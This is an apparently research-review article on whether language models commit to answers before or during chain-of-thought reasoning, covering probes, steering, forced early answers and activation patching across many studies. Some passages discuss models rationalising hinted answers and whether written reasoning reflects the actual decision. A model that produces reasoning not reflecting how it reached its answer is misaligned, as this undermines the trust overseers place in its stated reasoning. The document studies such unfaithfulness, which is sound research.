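Most of this evidence concerns models that weren't trained for long reasoning. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments with the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms and was considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions, even on Anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the chain.

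The method may be partly responsible, because Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used a linear probe to predict, before any reasoning, whether the model would call an external tool, such as a weather service. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. The researchers left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token, and they judged that it needed a different steering technique.

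At the highest strength, steering changed 11 to 79% of the choices, depending on the model, test set and direction. Control steering along a true-or-false direction from a set of logic problems changed none. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's response was that it could not play music. When steered toward tool use, it generated an argument that setting the volume to 100 was the right response.

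So an early direction can influence a reasoning model's choice, at least for this kind of decision. But the prompts differ in obvious ways that a probe could use, and some offer no tools at all. Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, turning 62% of refusals into tool calls on one test set, compared with 29% without reasoning. If steering only overwrote a finished decision, reasoning should not have made the model easier to steer. Steering acted on every token, so its effect may have built up over the chain.

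### The next word as a rival explanation

Han and colleagues explain some successful probes by the timing problem noted earlier, that the state just before a word has to encode that word. If a chain for the egg problem is about to mention 26, a probe that finds 26 may be detecting only the upcoming number rather than the model's conclusion. When the next candidate is also the final answer, a probe that detects the next word gives the same result as one that detects the conclusion.

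They separated the signals on the artificial two-step puzzle, where they had found that the final answer becomes readable only late in the chain. In chains by Qwen3.5-4B that ended correctly, they found 353 places where the chain first mentioned a wrong candidate before naming the right one. From the state at the token just before each mention, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. Both probes compress the hidden state and a vector for each candidate to four numbers apiece, then score each candidate by the dot product.

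The two targets need different null baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that learned only to avoid the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract each baseline and call the difference the emission gap:

gap = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

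K varies between puzzles, so they average the baselines, which gives 0.234 and 0.186. The probe named the next mention 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1% of the time:

gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.74, but does not account for variation between the probe's training runs. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.58 on the same puzzle. On a public set of problems about the order of five or seven objects, Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 0.51, but some of those positions may come after the answer has appeared in the chain.

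The result was much the same at layers 20, 24 and 28 of this 32-layer model, so the last layer's role in predicting the next word is unlikely to be the only reason it favours the next mention. The final answer was easiest to read just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer, accuracy was 18.2%, about the level of guessing. It rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

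An option can be readable even when the model rejects it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. At the end of the chain, a probe identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It remained highly accurate when the model had chosen a different option.

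### Could the probe have missed the answer?

Han and colleagues tested whether the probe scored only 22.1% because it was too weak to detect a signal. They added the vector of the correct candidate to each state, at full strength and at lower strengths, and retrained the probe. It then predicted the final answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. All three scores are above the 22.1% for unaltered states, so any natural signal of this form would have to be weaker than the weakest one they added.

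The check tests only for a signal along the planted direction, and the model may represent its future answer along a different one. The check was also less conclusive for Llama, whose unaltered score of 24.0% fell between the results for the two smaller doses, and on the object-ordering problems, where the probe could not detect even a tenth of the full dose.

The final answer was still weakly detectable. When Han and colleagues used the first wrong mention in every chain, including mentions that came after the right answer, accuracy across the 883 positions was 23.2% against a baseline of 18.7%, a small but statistically clear difference. This 4.5-point excess is only slightly larger than the 3.5 points in the main test, so the main test may have had too few chains to confirm a weak signal.

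### A counterexample from the same study

In Han and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a probe over the whole text so far could often predict the final answer before the chain had mentioned any option. They fixed the rules before collecting the data and trained a second probe to predict the next option letter.

| Accuracy above baseline (points) | Next mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, puzzle | 73.2 | 3.5 |
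| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzle | 62.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23.0 | 62.8 |

The next word cannot explain the result in the last row, because the next letter was never the final answer at the positions tested. The recent text cannot explain it either, since a rule that repeated the last letter mentioned beat the baseline by only 17.5 points. In chains with positions both before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy was 73.1% before the mention and 90.0% after it, so the mention helped, but most of the signal was already present.

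The sizes of the two gaps can't be compared directly, because the next mention changes throughout a chain and is therefore harder to predict than the final answer, which is fixed. But the two targets ranked in the same order after a correction for how far each could rise above its baseline.

The results on the puzzle and on MMLU are compatible, since the puzzle takes two dependent steps while many MMLU questions need only recall. That difference is the most likely reason for the reversal, but Han and colleagues could not confirm it because the model, the probe and the choice of positions changed along with the task. In a later, exploratory test, results for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer at one of two layers, which suggests that the model is not the main cause. To complete the comparison, they ran the MMLU procedure on the puzzle, but the probes for the next mention failed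 to train properly. They rightly do not treat this failure as evidence that the states lacked the information.

In the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, where Han and colleagues' weaker, 64-token probe had failed to find early answers, the probe could also predict which wrong option the model was about to mention. It did so with 79.4% accuracy, compared with 30.3% for the final answer. But a control with shuffled labels scored 42.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, apparently because models tend to discuss options in alphabetical order. Han and colleagues therefore left this result out of their main argument.

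The next-word explanation mostly doesn't apply to Cox and colleagues' probe, because the probe used the state at the colon, where the next words are normally the start of the reasoning. A looser version could still apply. If the model is about to write that iPhones did not exist in 1945, its state may encode that fact, and the answer follows from it. Cox and colleagues doubt that w encodes a message such as "my answer is A". They think it represents a general concept, such as implausibility, that the model detects as it reads the question.

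This may also explain Han and colleagues' null result at the end of MMLU prompts. Their probe on a single state could detect planted signals, but it identified the position of the option the model eventually chose only 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can detect an anachronism as it reads, but to have an option letter ready it must also match its answer to a position in the list of options.

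### Interventions that settled nothing

Han and colleagues also tried to steer the model by pushing its layer 20 states in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. They decided to interpret the results only if pushing at the place where the model writes its answer changed that answer. It did so in none of 400 cases, so their steering results are not evidence for or against those of Cox and colleagues.

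In an exploratory test, they then replaced the whole state just before a mention of candidate B with the state from just before a mention of another candidate in the same chain. The model named the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the inserted state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

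The change in the next word is close to what we should expect, since the inserted state has to carry that word. The stability of the final answer is more interesting because it suggests that naming a candidate and choosing one are largely separate in this puzzle. But the chain still contained all its earlier steps, which the model could use to recover, and Han and colleagues had not specified beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

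### A leaning or a decision?

The steering experiments suggest that early answer signals are more than by-products, because directions found in the model's activations before it reasons can influence its final answer. Whether the model has already decided depends on what happens to the early answer during the reasoning, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, make persistence part of the definition. At each token of a response, they compute how probable the model finds each possible verdict if it had to continue with one there:

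δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model counts as committed from the earliest token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), provided δ doesn't change sides between that token and the verdict. This measure doesn't use a probe. In one test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was asked whether the sum of four numbers is even and told to write five lines ending in a verdict. It committed in all 96 runs, on average 17 tokens before the verdict, which came at about token 43.

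This definition works only in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that uses no future information and stops once δ is at least 2 in size and its recent values agree in sign. The rule stopped almost immediately, and its answer matched the final one in 52% of runs. The model's early preference was strong but did not predict its final answer, and it changed sides about four times on average. The same rule was right 95% of the time when the question was whether one sum is larger than another, so the reliability of a confident early preference depends on the task.

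An existing chain can also override an answer that the model clearly had. Dalton gave 100 additions to two versions of Olmo-3-7B, which answered 99 and 98 of them correctly without reasoning. For ten additions that both versions could answer directly, the earlier version had written a chain that ended in a wrong sum. When Dalton had both versions continue from those chains, the earlier one repeated the wrong sum all ten times and the later one seven times.

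Cox and colleagues' misleading chains also suggest that a readable early answer is more a leaning than a decision. On Anachronisms, the early answer is almost perfectly readable, yet a few false statements can reverse it in most cases. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model keeps them unless something in the text counts against them.

However, the misleading chains present false statements as the model's own reasoning, and a person who had made up their mind might also reconsider after reading such notes. The early answer on Anachronisms also predicts almost perfectly the model's final answer when its chain is left undisturbed, so in normal use a leaning of this kind behaves much like a decision. The difference between the two matters when the model makes a mistake or finds something new partway through the chain.

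### What would be more convincing?

A stronger study would use questions with at least four options, because with only two, any damage that changes the answer also produces the target answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each intervention to produce a specific answer and counts only changes to that answer. A model reduced to guessing would rarely pass such a test on four-option questions, and intervening along random directions would measure how often it did.

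The probe would have to predict the model's answer on chains that end in a wrong answer, and a second probe would use the same states to predict which candidate answer the chain mentions next. If neither could be predicted early, testing the probe on a planted signal would show whether it could have found one. Han and colleagues list a larger test on wrong chains and a complete comparison of tasks and models among the experiments they have not yet run.

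The intervention should change only the early state and then let the model reason without further interference. If the chain and the answer both moved to the option the experimenter chose, the early state would have had the influence that Cox and colleagues suspect. If the model reasoned its way back to its original answer, the early state held at most a tendency toward an answer. The experimenter would first have to show that the method can change an answer at all, which Han and colleagues' steering failed to do. The altered states should also stay within the range that the model normally produces. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tests this by comparing the shift from each intervention with the natural differences between trials.

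Hints can create an early leaning without direct edits to the hidden states. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran each question with and without a hint and called the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option. Their probes, applied before the chain began, predicted these switches about as well as GPT-5-nano detected them from the whole chain. The paired runs show what the model would have answered without the hint, which a probe on a single run can't establish. They don't show when the hint took effect, so the experimenter would still need to track the answer through the chain. Considering only answers that last for several sentences, as Datta and colleagues did, would avoid counting brief fluctuations as changes of answer.

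## Why does telling a model to stop and answer often fail?

The simplest way to use an early answer is to interrupt the model and ask for it. Boppana et al. and Datta et al. both build on Lanham et al. (2023), who cut chains short to check whether models rely on the reasoning they write. If the answer changes when part of the chain is missing, the missing part presumably mattered, but the interruption itself can also change the answer.

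### Stopping Llama partway through

Afzal and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a question and the first part of its own chain, then told it to "stop all computation" and give the correct answer in two or three words, "if you already know it". They did not train the model to follow such instructions. For 100 questions per dataset, annotators compared the model's answers at three points in the chain with the answer it gave without interruption.

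| Answers out of 100 | Same as final answer | Changed from wrong to right | Correct when stopped | Correct with no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, 50% of chain | 40 | 15 | 37 | 38 |
| AQuA, 70% | 48 | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| AQuA, 99% | 81 | 5 | 59 | 38 |
| Olympiad, 30% | 21 | 3 | 18 | 19 |
| Olympiad, 50% | 28 | 2 | 22 | 19 |
| Olympiad, 99% | 57 | 2 | 33 | 19 |
| Cn-k12, 30% | 37 | 7 | 32 | 24 |
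| Cn-k12, 50% | 42 | 7 | 33 | 24 |
| Cn-k12, 99% | 88 | 3 | 47 | 24 |

In one example, the model had to divide a sample of 45 students in proportion among a school's 300 freshmen, 200 sophomores and 400 juniors. It was interrupted 30% of the way through its chain, in the middle of the word "grade", before it had calculated anything. It still gave the right answer, "15, 10, 20". But the question listed that answer as one of four options and the numbers are easy, so the model may not have needed a chain at all.

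When the model was told to stop and answer halfway through its chain of thought, its answer usually differed from the one it gave after finishing the chain. Afzal and colleagues conclude that prompting a model to stop early does not work well enough, and suggest training models to write shorter chains instead.

### How much of the failure comes from the instruction?

The rows for 99% are a check on the instruction, because only the last three or four tokens of an average chain are missing. The answer still differed from the final one in 19 cases on AQuA, 43 on Olympiad and 12 on Cn-k12. The missing tokens may sometimes have contained the answer, but the calculation leading up to it should normally have been there.

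Accuracy follows a similar pattern. On the full test sets, 56, 53 and 55% of Llama's uninterrupted chains were correct. If the samples of 100 were typical, asking for an answer 99% of the way through a chain did not lower accuracy on AQuA, but lowered it by about 8 points on Cn-k12 and about 20 on Olympiad.

The 512-token limit on generation explains some of the mismatches, especially on Olympiad, because an interrupted answer cannot match a final answer that the chain never reached. But those chains presumably counted as wrong even without the interruption, so the limit can't explain why interrupting the model made it miss problems it otherwise got right.

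Token limits can also mislead. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), reasoning seemed to protect a model from committing to a wrong answer with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but not with a limit of 4,096.

We can use the 99% rows to make a rough correction to the midpoint results. Suppose that the instruction spoils the same share of answers at both points. The share of answers already available halfway through is then

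share = (matches at 50%) / (matches at 99%)

which gives 40/81 = 0.49 for AQuA, 28/57 = 0.49 for Olympiad and 42/88 = 0.48 for Cn-k12. The raw figures make Olympiad look much worse than the other two, but the corrected ones are almost identical.

The hypothesis that led to the experiment was that the answer might be present early on Olympiad and Cn-k12. The corrected shares show no sign that it was available sooner on those datasets than on AQuA. The estimate is crude, with a sampling error of roughly 9 points for Olympiad. AQuA's five options also allow accidental matches, so its true share is probably somewhat lower.

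### Did half a chain beat no chain?

In Afzal and colleagues' table, stopping halfway did slightly better than using no chain on Olympiad (22 against 19) and Cn-k12 (33 against 24), and slightly worse on AQuA (37 against 38). However, they write that it did slightly better on AQuA and Cn-k12, which they describe as the two datasets where later steps did not improve the success probe. The probe stayed flat on Olympiad and Cn-k12, so "AQuA" is most likely a slip for "Olympiad".

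Even so, the gains are uncertain. If we treat the two figures for Cn-k12 as coming from separate samples of 100, the difference of nine is only about 1.4 standard errors.

The baseline for AQuA is also in doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama solves only 9.2% of AQuA problems without a chain, compared with 38% in this table. For each of the other two datasets, the two figures differ by less than two points. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the lower figure suggests that many direct answers were in a form that could not be marked correct. Half a chain either adds nothing on AQuA or quadruples the model's accuracy, depending on which baseline is right.

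### What might be going wrong

There are at least five explanations for a poor answer after an interruption, and they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model has not computed the answer yet | Later cuts do better, and other ways of reading the same partial chain do no better |
| The model has computed the answer, but at positions or layers that the answer token does not draw on | A probe finds answers that a prompt misses |
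| The interruption is unlike anything in training | Answers are poor even with nearly the whole chain, and some models cope much better than others |
| The short format removes computation that the model needs | Accuracy recovers when the model may write a few more lines |
| The model is unsure and guesses | A different wording produces a different answer, but not a better one |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same chain. We would expect the steep rise between the midpoint and 99% if the model had often not yet computed the answer at the midpoint. The losses that remain at 99% suggest a problem with the interruption or the format.

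The wording of Afzal and colleagues' prompt makes their results harder to interpret. The phrase "If you already know it" allows the model to decline, and a refusal would presumably count as a changed answer. Their table caption, however, describes the prompt as a request for the model's best guess. The prompt's limit of two or three words is enough for the name of an option but may be too short for an Olympiad answer that is a long expression or a list of solutions.

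### Two requests for the same answer

If a model has a settled answer that it can state, the wording of the request should make little difference. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The researchers cut finished chains at many points, added each of two answer prompts to the same truncated text, and allowed 32 tokens for each reply.

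The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain, but only 16% of the time in the final third. Their accuracy over all 46,360 pairs differed by only 0.9 points, so neither wording was simply defective. Many of the early answers seem to be guesses that depend on how the question ends.

This makes it unlikely that the model has settled early on an answer it can report. The model could still have an early answer that neither prompt can elicit, since it would have to guess in that case too.

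A model that is still guessing can also give the same answer repeatedly. On one MATH-500 problem, the distilled model received the same prompt every 64 tokens and gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it worked out the correct answer, 46. Checking whether a model has settled on an answer by repeating one prompt is therefore less reliable than checking with different prompts.

Mo and colleagues also labelled by hand 134 cases in which repeated prompts agreed on a wrong answer. In 76 of them the model had not converged on any answer, in 33 it had settled on the wrong one, and in 25 the prompt's format had caused the error. These cases come from one model and one benchmark, and the prompts had to agree only over a short window, which raises the share of unconverged answers. Still, almost one error in five came from the format alone, so a wrong forced answer is weak evidence about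 the model's reasoning.

When reasoning adds little, the immediate answer may be good enough. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests a model on forecasting questions by giving it an empty thinking section and the start of an answer. On 67% of the questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. On about two-thirds of the questions, the chain mainly raised the probability of a candidate the model already favored at the start.

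### When the model may write a few more lines

Telling a model to answer leaves it free to keep writing, but pre-filling the start of its answer makes it answer immediately. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, compared the two approaches after cutting the chains of three reasoning models. In one condition, they ended the thinking section and let the model write its answer section freely. In the other, they also inserted the opening of an answer box, so the next tokens had to be the answer.

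With no box, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and a version of it trained further for brevity both often kept reasoning in the answer section when the cut came very early. GPT-OSS-20B consistently gave only an answer. Ehab and colleagues attribute this to its better instruction tuning, which is training to follow prompts. This fits the idea that an interruption can fail because a model has not learned to handle it, although GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and has a different design.

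The box can prevent computation that the model still needs to do, even after a complete chain. When Ehab and colleagues removed the box, accuracy on MATH-500 went up even without early stopping. Many of these problems have answers that are not single numbers, and the models often finished the work in the answer section. On a question about multiplying polynomials, the distilled model's whole chain restated how to expand the product and match the terms, but never reached the result.

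With the box, this model scored 77.4% on MATH-500 after full chains. Mo and colleagues found that it scored 90.7% on the same benchmark when it finished its own way. They sampled and graded the answers differently, so the box may not account for the entire gap, but the gap is large enough to matter. A forced answer can be wrong even when the model needed only one more short calculation to get it right.

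The same effect appears on a larger scale when models are asked to answer without any chain. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models for only the final answer. In a separate condition, they also began the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens. With the instruction alone, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the MATH-500 questions, and about two-thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step.

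| Correct answers on MATH-500 | Asked for the answer only | Answer pre-filled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a long reply to the request | 38.0% | 17.7% |
| Questions with a short reply to the request | 24.3% | 27.9% |

On the questions with long replies, a normal chain of thought reached 46.9% accuracy. Asking therefore did better than pre-filling only when the model reasoned before answering. Ariel and colleagues also tried six wordings of the request. A model's accuracy rose when a wording led it to write more, but pre-filled accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six. Even when the request forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were long.

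A pre-filled slot is therefore a more consistent measure of what a model can answer immediately, while an instruction often measures an answer plus some reasoning. The choice of method can change the conclusion. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought prompting added 2.7 points on MATH-500 over requested answers and 16.0 over pre-filled ones. Pre-filling can also affect the answers, though, as one of the 29 models answered quite differently when the researchers began its reply, even compared with its own short answers.

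Whether answering without written reasoning lowers a model's accuracy depends on the kind of question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with increasingly strict instructions not to reason in writing. On open-ended questions, the strict instruction raised the share of replies that contained only an answer from almost zero to about 40%, averaged over the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled. It also lowered their accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

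The same difference may explain why stopping Llama at 99% seemed harmless on AQuA, where it could name an option, but hurt so much on Olympiad. Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same questions with and without candidate answers and found that answer-only replies were easier to produce when candidates were included, so the questions' topic and difficulty don't fully explain the effect.

The best test of the training explanation would be to train a model to answer from interrupted chains, then compare it with the original on the same partial chains. *Concise-9B* (2026) offers partial evidence. It describes a model with shorter reasoning whose complete chains are nearly as accurate as those of Qwen3.5-9B would be if each stopped at the ideal point. This shows that a model can learn to write less, but not that it can learn to cope with an interruption.

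### Giving the partial chain to another model

If the reasoning so far settles the question and the interruption is the only problem, another model should be able to work out the answer from the text. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* with seven reasoning models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. After 1,500 tokens, they either forced the reasoning model to answer or gave a different model the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the chain.

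One of these readers was Jev, a decision model that scores a fixed list of options in one pass and writes no text. The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers used both through an option-scoring interface and as a text generator. When a chain finished within 1,500 tokens, the researchers used its own answer in every condition.

| Mean accuracy | No reasoning | After 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
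| Reasoning model, forced to answer | 53.4% | 71.7% |
| Luna, choosing an option | 54.2% | 72.9% |
| Luna, writing an answer | 55.2% | 72.5% |
| Jev | 68.0% | 75.8% |

Complete chains gave 76.9%. Jev recovered most of the loss, and it beat forced answering by 8.6 points on the questions where the cut took effect. It still led by about 8 points when both received the same 1,000 tokens. At first sight, the reasoning models seem bad at using what they have written.

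But Jev is already 14.6 points ahead with no reasoning to read, so much of its advantage may come from its own ability to answer the questions. Luna is a fairer comparison because it starts about level with the reasoning models. It recovers only 1.2 of the 5.2 points that forced answering loses, so even a reader of similar ability apparently could not get most of the lost answers from the partial text. That favours the simplest explanation, that the model had not finished working out the answer, although Luna is a different model and saw only the end of each long chain.

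The two rows for Luna also compare two ways of requesting an answer. Choosing among scored options prevents the model from rambling or inventing a fifth option, but it gained only 0.4 points over writing a short answer. The comparison is imperfect because the two interfaces may not run the same underlying system. Still, it suggests that when a capable model is given the options, the method of reading its answer matters little as long as the answer is usable. Luna's written replies were not always usable, and when the models read complete chains, asking Luna a second time after an unusable reply raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 77.0%.

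Wang and colleagues forced answers from the reasoning models in two ways. For five models, they opened a new conversation with thinking switched off, quoted the partial chain, and asked for a letter and a confidence score. Forced answering trailed Jev by 2.9 points in this group. For GPT-OSS 120B and GLM-5.3 Flash, they closed the thinking section, began the answer with "Answer:", and allowed four more tokens. Here it trailed Jev by 7.2 points.

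The worst case was GPT-OSS 120B, which averaged 59.9% when forced to answer and 70.0% with full chains, while Jev scored 70.2% from its partial chains. Pre-filling may have hurt these two models, which would be a reason not to treat it as the better method in general. But no model received both kinds of request, so the difference could come from the models themselves.

### Could the answer be out of reach?

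The model might also have worked out the answer somewhere the answer token cannot use it. Position alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, though. Boppana and colleagues point out that a forced answer can draw on activations from all layers of the preceding text.

The layer where the answer appears is a more plausible obstacle. If the answer appears only in the upper layers of an earlier state, the few layers left above them may not be enough to turn it into output. Adding tokens that ask for the answer doesn't remove this limit.

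If models often encoded answers that they couldn't give when told to stop, probes should find many answers that prompts miss. But for R1 on MMLU, probes and forced answering were about equally accurate from the start of the chain. On sums with two operations, Qwen2.5-7B's direct answers were right far more often than the best probe's predictions from before the model began to write. Encoded but inaccessible answers are therefore not a good general explanation, though they may account for some failures.

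Neither comparison involves Llama on the problems that Afzal and colleagues used. The only probe on those problems predicted whether the model would succeed, not which answer it would give. Activation patching can address the question more directly because the experimenter chooses which state the answer token receives and at which layer.

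## Can hidden states from the chain make a direct answer correct?

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied a hidden state from a step-by-step run into the last prompt token of a direct-answer run of the same problem, always at the same layer. In the direct run, they instructed the model to give only the final number, without steps, but allowed it to write up to 400 tokens. They counted a patch as successful if the last number in the reply was the right answer.

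They did this for every token of the chain and about half of the layers. Without a patch, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. On 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer. Qwen solved 19.8% directly and 89.2% with a chain of thought, and at least one patch produced the right answer on 99.7%. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single state can hold enough information to solve the problem, even when the chain it comes from ends in a wrong answer.

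### Nearly three thousand tries

The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks because each problem gets so many tries. Llama's chains on GSM8K average about 179 tokens, and 16 layers then give some 2,900 patched runs per problem. If each run had an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success in n runs would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.002 and n = 2,900, this is 1 − 0.998²⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997, so a method that failed 499 times in 500 would score 99.7%.

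The runs are not independent, since neighbouring states resemble each other. But even if 2,900 patches amounted to only 100 independent tries, a success rate of about 5% per try would be enough to reach a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Someone also has to know the right answer to tell which run succeeded.

The same thing happens when a model answers a question many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt keeps rising with the number of attempts, on GSM8K and other benchmarks. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports results on 441 hard geometry problems. A single attempt was right 24% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 69% of the problems, but a method that chose among the 16 without an answer key solved only 38%.

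The same difficulty appears in earlier patching research. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses two-step factual questions and copies a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so the model can process it again. For 32 to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one pair of layers led to the right answer. The paper does not present this as a practical method, because only some pairs work and one would have to know which in advance.

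*Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to decide which states to patch in Llama 2 7B on questions of this kind. Accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% for a chain of thought. The classifier patched almost every position, so selecting the useful states probably contributed little to even this small gain.

### What an average patch does

The average success rate is better evidence because it also counts the failures. Averaged over the four quarters of the chain, a patch gave the right answer about 26% of the time for Llama and 29% for Qwen. These rates are higher than those of the unpatched direct answers (8.7% and 19.8%) but far below the accuracy of the chains.

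The success rate also depended on which token the state came from. For Llama, it was 41.8% for verbs and 36.1% for the people and things in the problem, but 19.2% for the results of calculations and 13.2% for the numbers that went into them. In the egg problem, we'd therefore expect a state at "eats" to work about twice as often as one at 13. The kind of token should not matter if any disturbance of the direct run worked equally well.

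Mehrafarin and colleagues tested the effect of disturbance more directly with random vectors. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and turned each state away from its original direction while keeping its length. A cosine similarity of 1 to the original means no change, and 0 means the new direction is random.

| Cosine similarity to the original state | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
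|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still gave the right answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Whether a patch works depends on the direction of the hidden state. But rotating the state moderately usually doesn't stop a successful patch from working, so success doesn't require the state's exact values.

It is harder to say how much better real states are than random ones. Real states score 100% because the researchers included only patches that had already worked. A fairer comparison for a random vector would be another real state from the same chain. About 650 of the 2,900 patches per problem worked in this sample, or 22%. Problems on which patches often work also contribute more patches to the test, so a different state from the same chain would have succeeded at least 22% of the time, and probably much more often. Random vectors succeeded 20.7% of the time, which is not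 far below that minimum. Testing random vectors on all patches, including the ones that had failed, would settle the question. Mehrafarin and colleagues avoided this because noise could turn some failures into successes by chance, but a fair comparison requires knowing how often that happens.

Surprisingly, random vectors sometimes worked too. They contain no information about the problem, so the model must have found the answer using the question, which is still in the prompt. On some problems, the direct answer was already right without a vector. On others, the random vector may have disrupted the model's tendency to reply with only a number, so that it wrote out some working.

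### Early states get the model to write

Early states from the chain worked better than later ones, though we might expect the opposite if the chain builds up the answer step by step.

| Source of the state | Success, Qwen | Success, Llama | Llama replies with full reasoning | Llama replies with only an answer | Success of those bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the chain | 36.0% | 33.6% | 21.9% | 32.9% | 9.1% |
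| Second quarter | 28.3% | 25.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| Third quarter | 27.4% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| Last quarter | 23.2% | 22.0% | 9.8% | 48.6% | 15.3% |

The reason seems to be what the model writes after the patch. It often showed its steps even though it was told not to. Over the whole chain, Llama's replies were correct 62.5% of the time when they contained full written reasoning, 51.8% when they were mostly equations, and 10.8% when they gave only an answer. The last figure is hardly better than the 8.7% for direct answers without a patch.

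We can calculate how much each type of reply contributes to the successes from its share of replies and its success rate. For states from the first quarter of the chain, bare answers account for only about 9% of the successes, and replies with at least some working account for nearly all the rest. For states from the last quarter, bare answers account for about a third. Success declines from the first quarter to the last mostly because later states less often lead the model to write out its reasoning.

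Early states help when the model goes on to compute but do little when it answers at once, which is close to the pattern we would expect if they held a method rather than a finished answer. Bare answers from late states are right more often, as we would expect if some of them contain a result that the chain has already worked out. When Mehrafarin and colleagues counted only replies shorter than 25 tokens, at least one patch from the last quarter succeeded on 94.5% of the problems, compared with 80.5% for the first quarter. These figures again allow many tries, but the number of tries was about the same for both quarters.

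The earliest states may not even contain a method, because chains often begin with a stock phrase such as "Let's break it down step by step". A state from that phrase probably contains little about how to solve the specific problem, though it can indicate that the reply will be a worked solution.

"A way of working" is therefore a fair description of what early states carry, but it may be an overstatement. The states could carry a plan for this problem, such as subtracting the eggs she eats and bakes with and then multiplying by the price. Or they could carry only a tendency to write steps, after which the model solves the problem as it would have done anyway. The patched runs that contained full reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, less often than Llama's ordinary chains, so the overall rates don't show that the patch did more than prompt the model to start writing steps.

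### A patch that can only choose the first word

The last layer provides a stricter test because we know exactly what a patch there can do. Information never moves down through the layers, so a state inserted there affects only the choice of the next token. The experiment is then equivalent to choosing the first token of the reply and letting the model continue.

Patches at Qwen's last layer nevertheless had the highest success rate of any layer, at 35.3%. So starting the reply with a word from the chain worked as well as inserting a state in the middle of the model, where many later layers could still use it. For Llama, the best layer was the 17th of 32, at 32.7%, but late layers averaged 30.0%, almost the same as middle layers (31.4%). Even early layers, whose states have had little processing, reached 19.6%.

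The first word can be the answer itself, but more often it seems to commit the model to a sentence that leads to a calculation. Bare answers are right only one time in ten, too rarely to explain the successes. In many of the examples that Mehrafarin and colleagues print, the reply starts with the word whose state they copied, such as "find", "need" or "splitting".

### Solutions hidden in failed chains?

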